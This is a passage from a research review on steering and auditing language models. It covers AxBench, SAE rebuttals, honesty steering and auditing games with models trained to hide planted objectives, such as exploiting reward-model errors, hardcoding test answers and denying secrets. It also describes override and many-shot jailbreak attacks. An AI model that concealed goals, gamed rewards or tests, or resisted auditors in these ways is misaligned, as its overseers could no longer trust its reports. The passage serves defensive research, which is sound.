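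The lowest score above zero is 1, so the averages also limit how often a method can have succeeded. The SAE-steered answers averaged 0.165, so at least 83% of them must have scored zero. For prompting, between 11% and 55% of answers scored zero.

A feature can reliably indicate a concept without helping to make the model write about it. The linear probe was almost the best detector but almost the worst steering method. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick a better SAE feature for each concept, the average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

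The detection half of the benchmark was also fairly easy. A classifier that used only word counts, and nothing from the model, reached an AUC of 0.914. The steering results are more informative, although they depend on the judge. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that five people each rated 30 steered answers to check the judge in the original benchmark. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.58 and with one another's at 0.57. The judge was about as reliable as another person, which is not very reliable for a single answer but probably good enough to tell a score of 0.9 from one of 0.2 over 500 concepts.

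### Bad labels or bad features?

The SAEs may have done badly because some of their machine-written labels were wrong. If a feature labelled "baseball" really promoted lists of numbers, steering with it would produce numbers, and AxBench would score that as a failure. Wu and colleagues themselves thought poor labels explained part of the result.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this using labels from people. Users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, tag their posts by topic. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which an SAE feature was active, and treated a high share as predicting a certain tag. They matched features to tags by how accurate these predictions were, using a score that balances false alarms against misses. They dropped tags with too few posts, along with features that a quick test suggested would have little effect on the model's output, and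 kept the 50 best matches.

They did this for 11 forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, at two layers of Gemma-2-9B. To steer, they held a feature at a fixed value, chosen for that feature, while the model answered. On several forums the SAEs came close to LoRA's AxBench score of around 0.6, which is more than three times what SAEs had scored there. Prompting still did better overall, but the SAEs nearly matched it on the concept rating, so most of the remaining gap must come from less fluent or less relevant answers. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

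Choosing the steering strength separately for each feature probably explains little of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report that they also chose it for each concept. The labels and the choice of features matter more, and one of the rebuttal's checks helps separate their effects. Selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their original machine-written labels. So AxBench's low score reflects both wrong labels and features that cannot steer well under any label. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that choosing features by when they are active is not the best way to choose them for steering.

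The rebuttal shows that some SAE features steer well, which AxBench had given little reason to expect. It doesn't show that a user with a particular concept in mind will find such a feature, because it selects 50 matches from a dictionary of 131,000 features and favours popular topics. The comparison with LoRA is also loose, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new, simpler labels, so LoRA might have too.

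### Is prompting an unfair rival?

The objection that Jørgensen and Hansen raise assumes that prompting owes its lead to instruction training. If so, prompting should gain more than steering as models get better at following instructions. This happened in AxBench, where prompting's score rose by about half from the 2B model to the 9B model, while the score of ReFT-r1, a steering method, did not rise.

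*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to the newer Gemma-3 models and trained steering vectors with a method called RePS. RePS trains the vector to make a response that contains the concept more likely than an ordinary response to the same instruction, rather than only to imitate responses that contain the concept. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a RePS vector scored 0.892, against 0.322 for difference-in-means and 1.075 for prompting. Much of the gap in AxBench therefore came from how people made steering vectors at the time. On Gemma-2-2B, the best RePS-trained edit beat prompting by 0.805 to 0.731. Prompting still scored higher on the larger models, with 1.486 against 1.230 on Gemma-3-12B and 1.547 against 1.269 on Gemma-3-27B.

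So the objection is probably right about where prompting gets its strength. But a steering method can draw on the same training. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, point out that a prompt also works by changing activations. Anyone with access to the model can run the same response with and without the prompt and subtract:

change at token t = h_t (with the prompt) − h_t (without it)

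They found that this change is large at some tokens and close to zero at others. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere, which may be why it does so much damage. Their replacement learns how hard to push at each token:

h → h + α · ReLU(u · h + b) · w

Here w is the steering direction, and u and b determine how strongly the edit applies to a given activation. If u · h + b is negative, the token's activation doesn't change. Training makes the edited activations resemble those a prompt produces, and where possible it uses only cases in which the prompt worked.

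This method scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model when applied at every layer, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. A constant vector trained the same way and applied at every layer scored 0.783 and 1.053, so most of the improvement over older vectors came from imitating prompts throughout the model, and varying the strength by token added less. Results were mixed on formatting instructions, such as dividing an answer into three sections. The best activation edit beat prompting on two of four models, but Gemma-2-9B followed 71.9% of the instructions with the edit and 85.7% with prompting. There is no obvious way for a single direction to represent the "three" in "three sections". Combining a prompt with an edit worked better than the prompt alone on all four models, although answers became less coherent on some of them.

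These results weaken the objection that the comparison is unfair, since the edits that match prompting draw on the same instruction training by copying what prompts do. Such edits also take far more effort than writing a prompt, although the prompting baseline involves some hidden effort too, because a second language model writes the prompts. Yang and colleagues also tried a fixed sentence with the name of the concept filled in. On Gemma-2-2B, this crude prompt raised the concept rating by 0.77 points out of 2, more than twice the 0.31 from difference-in-means, the simplest steering vector. The model-written prompts raised it by 0.96.

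Yang and colleagues also compared 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models for 11 side effects, including changes in fluency, factual knowledge, arithmetic, social bias and willingness to answer harmful requests. The activation edits that made the models express the concept more strongly than prompting all did more damage on average. On the 2B model, for example, Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept rating by 1.31 points but lowered the instruction rating by 0.48, while prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered the instruction rating by 0.11.

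Whether prompting is better depends on how much each side effect counts, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both strength and side effects. When they used weightings dominated by a few side effects, the figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. Someone who needs the strongest possible effect and can tolerate worse answers may still prefer steering.

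### Bringing out bad behaviour

AxBench's concepts are mostly harmless topics that a model will readily discuss. Safety researchers often want to elicit behavior that the developer trained the model to avoid, for instance to study deception. Prompting might work less well here because the model may refuse, or appear to comply without doing so, whereas steering doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

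*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared prompting with activation steering on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, using an automated judge to score the results out of 100. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on misaligned traits such as deception and manipulation (71.3 against 69.4) and on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9). It scored far lower on imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but cannot supply the facts that a role requires.

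Steering had a small lead on misaligned traits, but its answers were much less relevant and coherent. Across all behaviours, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted answers scored about 80 and about 88. A model that has stopped answering the question may get a high score for "hallucination" without showing much about how models hallucinate in practice.

Heyman and Vandeputte controlled for this problem by adjusting the steering until the answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. They tested three traits (evil, flattery and hallucination) on three small models, where their best method scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 out of 100, against 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for prompting. The difference-in-means vector, what most people mean by steering, scored between 28.9 and 34.8. On this evidence, an elaborate edit can bring out bad behaviour at least as well as a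 prompt, and clearly better on one model, but the simple edit is much worse.

### When someone else controls the text

The case for steering is stronger when the person trying to control the model does not control everything it reads. A user may tell the model to ignore a company's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, but has no direct access to the model's activations.

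Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this by trying to keep concepts out of a model's answers. Prompting again scored higher when there was no attacker. On Gemma-3-27B, a system prompt with an instruction to avoid the concept scored 1.258, against 1.031 for a RePS vector applied in reverse. The score is the same harmonic mean as before, except that it is now higher when the concept is absent.

The researchers then trained vectors for 20 simple rules, like those a system prompt might contain, and had the user explicitly ask the model to override its instructions.

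| Suppression score under attack | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| System prompt after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| RePS steering vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

This is the clearest case where steering beats prompting on a safety-relevant task. Prompting does worse here for the same reason it did better earlier, because a model that is good at following instructions will also follow the attacker's. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that the attack worked better on larger models, so steering might keep its advantage even as models improve in ways that otherwise favour prompting.

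Steering's advantage was smaller against many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the prompt with examples of the model breaking its rule. On Gemma-3-12B, steering clearly beat a system prompt placed before the user's message but only matched one placed after it. However, the model is prone to reveal a system prompt placed after the user's message.

These experiments compare steering only with other ways of instructing the model. The researchers used simple programs to decide whether an answer broke one of the 20 rules. A company could run the same programs on each answer before sending it, and ask the model for a new one if it broke a rule. Steering would have to beat this method too, at least for rules this easy to check.

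A steered model that resists one attack isn't necessarily safer overall. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that steering consistently changes how often jailbreaks succeed. Steering vectors partly overlap with the direction that controls refusal, so an edit meant to change something else can also make the model more likely to help with harmful requests.

### Steering towards honesty

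Sometimes the system prompt contains the harmful instruction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.3-70B to play a role in which it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in code, and to deflect questions from the person affected. They learned an honesty direction from 50 such scenarios and tested it on 112 others.

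Steering raised honesty to between 62 and 77 out of 100, depending on the method, and coherence stayed near 88. Two of the methods steered only the tokens whose activations fell on the dishonest side of a boundary. They harmed the model's general abilities less than adding the same vector to every token did, which fits Heyman and Vandeputte's finding that prompts leave many tokens almost unchanged. Outside these scenarios, the direction doubled the rate at which AuditBench models revealed their hidden behaviours.

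This experiment compared the steered model with two unsteered ones, one given an honest system prompt and the other given the malicious one. The results show that steering can largely undo a bad instruction, but not that it does so better than a second instruction to tell the truth. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) found that spreading the steering over many layers made six of seven models more honest than no steering or single-layer steering did, but it also didn't compare steering with a prompt to be honest.

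*The Agent Knew* (2026) suggests caution in using such directions on AI agents. The directions that best detected false reports did not reduce lying when added to the activations, much as the best detectors in AxBench were poor at steering. A separate honesty direction cut the share of false reports from 71% to 44% when the agent rewrote the reports, but the improvement did not carry over when the agent continued whole tasks under steering.

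Prompts also seem poorly suited to auditing a model that suspects it is being tested. Such a model may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and telling it that the situation is real may only add to its suspicion. A steering vector adds nothing to the text. But to find out whether steering works better, an auditor would need a model whose behaviour in ordinary use is already known, and would have to try both the vector and a range of prompts on it. Otherwise, the auditor could not tell whether a change under steering shows how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it or is only a side effect of disturbing its activations.

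## Do white-box tools help auditors find planted behaviours?

Detection and steering both start from a known concept, but an auditor often doesn't know what to look for, or whether the model has a hidden aim or habit at all. The auditor must work that out before a probe or a steering vector is useful. Asking the model may not help, since it can refuse to discuss what it conceals. White-box tools ought to do well at auditing, and they seemed to in their first prominent test.

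### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a secret aim, then asked teams of researchers who knew nothing about the training to find out what was wrong with it. They called this exercise an auditing game.

The aim involved reward models. When developers train a language model on human preferences, people rate some of its answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate those ratings and scores the rest. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues wrote documents about fictional mistakes of this kind, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and trained the language model on them. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of the mistakes. The model went on to exploit others that appeared only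 in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to admit to any of this.

Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used SAEs, conversational attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send text to the model and did not find the objective.

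This raised hopes for SAEs because the game was much closer to a real audit than a classification benchmark is. The teams did not know the answer, the model had learned to conceal it, and the team that could only talk to the model lost. The game also required discovery, the task that should suit SAEs best.

But the game couldn't show how much the SAEs had contributed, because the winning teams had both the weights and the training data, and the losing team had neither. The training data was also an unusually strong clue. The researchers had planted the objective with documents that explicitly described the reward models' mistakes, so anyone who searched for the right words would find them. A developer auditing its own model also has the training data, but is unlikely to find the model's hidden aim written out in it. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the data, researchers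 would need more than four teams, including some with only the weights and some with only the data.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an investigator agent that can start afresh each time. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run it used an interpretability tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. A single agent won the game 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and when the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

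Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning. This is better evidence for white-box tools than the original game provided, but the researchers had developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, and the evidence comes from one model with one hidden objective. A separate agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in other models, but people then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

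### Three models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three families of models, in which each model uses a small piece of knowledge but denies having it.

The Taboo models, made from Gemma 2 9B, each give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it. The second model, made from Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The instruction might be to answer in Polish or as a telegram. The model follows the instruction but will not reveal it. The third family, also made from Gemma 2 9B, has one version that treats every user as a woman and another that treats every user as a man. Both deny knowing the user's gender.

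The auditor was a smaller language model that received one exchange with the target, plus any tool output, and had to guess the secret. Some exchanges began with an ordinary request, such as asking for a hint, and others with a direct demand for the secret. The auditor could use black-box tools only on exchanges that began with a direct demand.

The white-box tools all produced text for the auditor to read. The logit lens treats a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the words the model would then predict. A similar tool, called "nearest words" in the table, lists the words whose vectors most resemble the activation. The SAE supplied either words related to its active features or written descriptions of those features.

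| Auditor's extra information | Secret word: ordinary / demand | Encoded instruction: ordinary / demand | User's gender: ordinary / demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 / 1.1 | 23.7 / 13.4 | 51.8 / 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 84.0 / 4.1 | 18.5 / 21.4 | 68.2 / 66.2 |
| Nearest words | 85.1 / 2.8 | 48.8 / 52.2 | 55.7 / 57.9 |
| SAE, related words | 84.7 / 2.9 | 35.0 / 42.5 | 57.6 / 60.7 |
| SAE, descriptions | 62.4 / 1.4 | 19.9 / 26.3 | 85.4 / 87.0 |
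| Prefilling | – / 4.3 | – / 95.9 | – / 95.5 |
| Persona sampling | – / 7.2 | – / 96.8 | – / 97.7 |

The figures for the secret word and the user's gender are percentages of correct guesses. For the encoded instruction, the auditor made five guesses, and the figure is a score out of 100 for how closely the best guess matched the true instruction.

White-box tools doubled the auditor's success at finding the secret word when the model was giving hints. Cywiński and colleagues therefore count this as the only one of their three settings where white-box tools did best. However, they tested no black-box tools on the hints, and they acknowledge that an auditor can sometimes guess the word from the hints alone. They tested both kinds of tool on prompts that demanded the word, where all of them almost completely failed and persona sampling did slightly better than the rest.

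The white-box tools collapsed on demands because the model only has to recognise a demand to refuse it, whereas it has to represent gold to give a hint about it. When the model refuses, the word may therefore never appear in its activations. Prefilling did badly because training had strongly suppressed that particular English word. It did notably better when combined with a request for the word in another language.

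On the encoded instruction, both black-box tools scored about 96, and the best white-box tool scored 52. Results from this setting are weak evidence about real audits, because the researchers had to pick an auditor that could not decode Base64, while anyone with an online decoder could read the instruction in seconds.

SAEs got their best result on the user's gender. Ordinary answers rarely gave it away, so an auditor with only the transcript did little better than chance. With the SAE's descriptions, the auditor was right 85.4% of the time. Persona sampling did even better on the demands, but it requires someone to take over the conversation. The SAE's result is therefore the relevant one for a monitor that can only watch users' real conversations.

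An auditor would also have to know which white-box tool to trust. The SAE's descriptions were the best of the four on gender and the worst on the secret word, while the nearest words were best on the encoded instruction and worst on gender. Persona sampling, which Marks and colleagues introduced in the same study that raised hopes for SAEs, was the best tool on demands in all three settings.

The researchers also gave the auditor readings from the original model, which had not been trained on the secret. On the hints about the secret word, these readings cut the auditor's success rate from 42.1% to between 8.9% and 29.9%. Irrelevant output from a tool can therefore mislead an auditor that trusts it. A stronger auditor might have ignored the readings, and might not have needed tools at all. Cywiński and colleagues concede that a capable auditor could probably extract these secrets by talking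 to the model over several turns.

### Fourteen behaviours in fifty-six models

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench partly to test auditing on more than a single model or a single exchange. In one of its 14 planted behaviours, the model praises the work of Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. In another, it cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the tests' expected answers.

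The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with synthetic documents (SDF) and with example conversations (TD). They then trained the models not to confess, which was necessary because SDF models had confessed on about 51% of test prompts and TD models on about 9%, even though the example conversations never described the behaviour.

The training against confession also took two forms. In the milder form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the researchers collected conversations in which the model would have confessed, rewrote the replies to remove the admissions, and trained the model to imitate the result. The harsher form, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), uses the rewritten replies as good examples and the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. After KTO, confession fell to about 2% for SDF models and 1% for TD models. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with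 the two forms of training against confession gives four types of model, or 56 models across the 14 behaviours.

The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025. It could always set the target's system prompt and hold multi-turn conversations with the target. In every condition except the baseline, it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it wrote ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent did 16 runs with each tool on each of the 56 models, or 896 runs per tool.

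Three of the tools are scaffolded black-box tools, in which a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them on the target and returns the answers. The agent can add a hint about what to explore. One tool uses prefilling, another uses persona sampling, and the third uses text completion, where the target continues raw text without the chat format.

With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With each of the three scaffolded tools, it succeeded in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% of runs respectively. These gains of 16 to 23 points are far larger than the noise in 896 runs. No white-box tool did as well on average, and the one that let the agent steer the target towards honesty did much worse than chat alone, succeeding in only 22.3% of runs.

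The baseline was high considering that the models were trained to hide something, partly because ten guesses is a lot. Flattery, attempts to form an emotional bond and self-promotion also appear in nearly every answer the models give, so the agent can spot them without a confession. According to the discussion under the post by Sheshadri and colleagues, the training against confession worked well for some behaviours and hardly at all for others, and it is difficult to train a model to keep a secret under every unfamiliar kind of question.

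Unusual ways of sampling the model explain only part of the black-box success. When the agent had to use prefilling by itself, it did no better than with chat, and ordinary persona sampling helped only modestly. Most of the gain came from the second model, with its large batches of prompts. The researchers did not test a scaffolded version of plain chat, in which the second model would ask 100 varied questions, so it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from the odd formats and how much from asking more questions, particularly as the answers did not count towards the agent's limit.

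The white-box tools were also more rigid. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle each gave the agent one fixed report based on 50 generic prompts, so the agent could not use them to investigate a topic it had started to suspect. It could, however, give the scaffolded tools a hint and write its own prompts when steering. AuditBench therefore compares particular tools, some much more flexible than others, and only indirectly compares access to activations with access to text.

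### Harder models defeat both kinds of tool

The averages combine four types of model with very different results. The SDF models with the milder SFT training were the easiest to audit. On these, white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Activation oracles beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, and steering with a vector derived from prefills did so on 6. But each type has only 224 runs per tool, so the 40.2% alone has a standard error of more than three points, and the 6.7-point gain is suggestive at best.

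White-box tools lowered success on the models with the harsher KTO training. The gains from black-box tools also shrank as the models got harder. On the hardest type, TD models with KTO training, no tool of either kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, which is well within the noise. The best scaffolded tool beat chat alone by an average of 22.5 points across all four types, so its lead on the other three must have averaged at least 29. Someone who tested only those three would have concluded that black-box auditing worked well.

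The successful runs suggest why the black-box tools lost their advantage. When the planted behaviour was favouring Anthropic researchers, chat alone rarely revealed anything, and no white-box tool helped. Scaffolded persona sampling exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on an SDF model and 16 of 16 on a TD model. When the target had to write the user's messages, it repeatedly wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then claimed other employers and saw that the answers changed.

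Sampling the user's side of the conversation worked because the target had been fine-tuned on many conversations involving Anthropic staff, which it then reproduced. Text completion was similarly effective on SDF models, which had learned their behaviour from raw documents. A model that picked up a bias during ordinary training might have no such concentrated material to reproduce. People usually raise the possibility that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusual traces as an objection to tests of white-box tools, but these black-box successes may depend on the same traces.

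When the researchers checked the transcripts, they noticed that the KTO models sometimes continued past the end of an answer and wrote the user's reply too. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had mistakenly used a user's message as the good example. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of invented user messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. Such faults could easily distort a comparison of auditing tools, especially those that sample the user's turn.

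### From evidence to a correct guess

Some tools produced relevant evidence but still failed to help the agent. The researchers had checked the tools' output during development, because full audits were too expensive to run for every design decision. In one check, they gave a tool's output to a language model and asked it straight away for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, a judge that already knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output pointed towards it. Tools that passed these checks often made no difference in a full audit. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

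Agents underuse tools. When given persona sampling, the agent typically called it 5 to 10 times and then returned to ordinary chat, even when instructed to use it often. It also used prefilling badly, starting the target's answers with words the target would probably have chosen anyway. A prefill is useful when it leads the target to say something it otherwise wouldn't. The scaffolded tools avoid this problem because another model supplies the variety.

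Tools can also give the agent false leads. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating the differences between the steered and normal answers. This probably accounts for much of the drop from 35.5% to 22.3%. The false confessions also qualify Herbster and colleagues' finding that an honesty direction doubled the rate at which AuditBench models revealed their behaviours. An auditor who doesn't know which behaviour was planted can't easily tell the false confessions from the true ones.

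Black-box tools can mislead in much the same way. The researchers gave the agent summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that holds many long conversations with a model and picks out the strangest. The agent succeeded about as often as it did with chat alone, but it found different behaviours. It caught a model that grew steadily more cheerful over a conversation, which single questions tend to miss, but overlooked behaviours it would normally have found. Petri's summaries seem to have replaced the agent's own exploration instead of adding to it.

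The third cause is that thinking of the right hypothesis is much harder than checking it. On the model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE returned features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a very good clue to someone who knows the answer. The agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and code, and never gave the model an impossible problem to see what it would do.

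An SAE helped the agent guess correctly that one model opposes AI regulation. The model is sceptical of particular AI laws but not of regulation in general, so a general chat is unlikely to reveal the behaviour. In the SAE's report, the agent found clusters of features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. It then questioned the model about specific policies in several fields and found that the model was sceptical only of those on AI.

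The counts for this case vary between versions of the paper. In one version, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE, 8 of 16 with it and 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling. In another, it succeeded in no runs with chat alone, 3 with the SAE, 5 with prefill-based steering, 14 with the activation oracle and 16 with scaffolded persona sampling. With so few runs, the results for a single case can shift considerably by chance. In both versions the SAE helped and a black-box tool helped much more, though in the second the activation oracle came close to the best black-box result.

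The researchers also used opposition to AI regulation as one of six behaviours for developing their tools, on models that had only had the milder SFT training. For instance, they chose the SAE's filter settings by how well the output pointed to the planted behaviour on those models. They had therefore tuned the SAE on the behaviour that provides its most favourable example. They developed the black-box tools on the same models, so this does not bias the comparison in an obvious direction. However, developing the tools on SFT-trained models could be one reason why results on those models did not hold for the others.

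### How far this counts against white-box auditing

One commenter under the post by Sheshadri and colleagues was surprised by how badly the white-box tools had done, and called their failure to outperform black-box tools a "meaningful negative update" on their use for auditing. The training against confession targets what the model says, so one might expect it to leave the model's internal knowledge alone and favour auditors who can read activations. The commenter had even thought it might be unfair to train models against black-box attacks but not white-box ones.

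Another commenter agreed, but said the poor results from today's SAEs and oracles don't rule out the many possible white-box methods that nobody has tried. The commenter still thought the results should make people less keen to look for more tools of this general type, since a lot of work on them had produced little.

 

A better white-box tool would have to help on the KTO-trained models, where current tools hurt auditors' results. It could do so only if those models' activations still contain usable evidence, and a test from May 2026, *NLA Verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, suggests that they do. The test applied natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in free text, to the AuditBench models and to versions not trained against confessing. KTO training almost completely prevented a language model from guessing the behaviour from the descriptions in one step,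 while SFT training did so only partly. But a judge that already knew the behaviour still found strong evidence of it in the descriptions after either kind of training.

The hidden knowledge may therefore survive in a form that an auditor cannot yet use, like the programming features that the agent failed to follow up. The judge's verdict is somewhat uncertain, because a judge that knows the answer can read it into a vague description. Running the same judge on descriptions from an unaltered Llama model would show how often that happens.

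A more capable investigator might also close some of the gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a weak auditor by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger agent might avoid the mistakes it made with the SAE's clues. But a stronger agent would presumably also do better with plain chat, so it is unclear whether white-box tools would improve relative to it.

The researchers name several other limits. Their main results come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and an agent could report that model's own odd habits instead of the planted one. They think further work on the tools could improve the scores. They also warn that narrow fine-tuning may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that arise on their own. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no uplift from tools that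 read activations on behaviour that nobody planted.

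## Do white-box tools explain behaviour that nobody planted?

When a released model does something odd that nobody deliberately trained it to do, there is no record of the cause to check an explanation against. The explanation can still be judged by how well it helps someone predict what the model would do with a different input, a standard researchers call counterfactual simulatability. For example, if a model makes a coding error because the names in the code mislead it, changing the names should prevent the error.

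Karvonen and colleagues applied this standard on a large scale in experiments with edited prompts, published in August 2026. Their pipeline is called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), and they tested activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) and SAEs.

### From an odd answer to a tested cause

CHIVE first samples answers from the target model. In the evaluation, each target model answered each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. About nine in ten prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 then screened the answers for unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt.

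In one case, a user had asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing this function, where r is a random number between 0 and 1:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(r × max) + min

With max = 10 and min = 2, the first part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated it in 26 of 30 replies. The screening model wrote a yes-or-no question to identify this mistake, and the pipeline used it to score every later reply.

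An agent then investigates by testing different edits to the prompt, with 30 new replies for each. When it renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. With "upper" and "lower" it still appeared about 57% of the time, and with "range" and "offset" about 20%. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference, so the surrounding code was not the cause. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters did still left the error rate at 73%. The agent concluded that Gemma relies on what the names suggest instead of following the arithmetic.

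Finally, a separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation. The evaluation keeps only investigations with an average score of at least 8 out of 10. A full investigation costs about $2 in model fees.

Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as right answers. They don't treat the written explanations that way because a language model wrote them and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

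### Three tools against a transcript

From each investigation, the researchers drew up to four claims that a specific edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had moved it by at most 15, and discarded anything in between. They left this wide gap to allow for sampling noise. With 30 replies before an edit and 30 after, the standard error on the change can be as high as 13 points, so a 50-point change is very unlikely to be due to chance. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each was a hypothesis that the investigating agent had thought worth testing.

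The researchers also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-8B.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and one claim, and gave a probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition it had nothing else. In the others, it could also call one tool up to five times:

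- **An activation oracle** answers a question in plain words about the activations in a chosen stretch of the conversation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, had reported that such models matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks.
- **An NLA** describes the activations at up to 32 chosen tokens, one at a time.
- **An SAE** lists the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens, with their labels.

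An NLA consists of two language models. One turns an activation h into a description z, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

h → z → ĥ, trained to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖²

Like an SAE, an NLA learns by reconstructing activations, but it has to pass the information through ordinary text. The reconstruction objective does not directly reward true descriptions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that NLA descriptions make false claims about the input at a rate that does not fall with training.

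None of the tools helped. The AUCs for the Gemma claims, with three different predictors, were:

| Predictor's information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The differences were tiny for Opus and GPT-5.5, but the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. No tool beat the transcript alone on the Qwen3-8B claims either. The tools also didn't help when the researchers let Qwen reason in writing before it answered. The predictor could then read that reasoning as well, and the transcript-only AUC rose to 0.87.

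Accuracy followed a similar pattern. With only the transcript, Opus correctly judged 73% of the true claims about Gemma and 74% of the false ones. With the NLA, it correctly judged 63% of the true claims and 81% of the false ones, and its overall accuracy fell by about two points. Always answering "true" would have been right 53% of the time.

The researchers probably did not just use the tools badly. They varied the number of calls and the number of tokens per call, but the gap from the baseline stayed between −0.012 and +0.004 and was never distinguishable from zero. They rewrote the instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool. For short conversations, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, so it could not miss the right one. A test of this size could miss an uplift of about 0.01, but an uplift that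 small would be of little use to an auditor.

### Both halves of the explanation, without the link

The tools usually detected both the part of the prompt that an edit would change and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge read the NLA descriptions for 479 true claims and look for any explicit statement that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. The judge found one for three claims, or 0.6%. When it read the descriptions of every token in the conversation, the figure was only 1.2%.

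Weaker clues were common. A second judge, which was not told which claims were true, found a supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. The clues therefore carried some information, but the predictor could already get nearly all of it from the conversation. Adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised AUC by 0.001.

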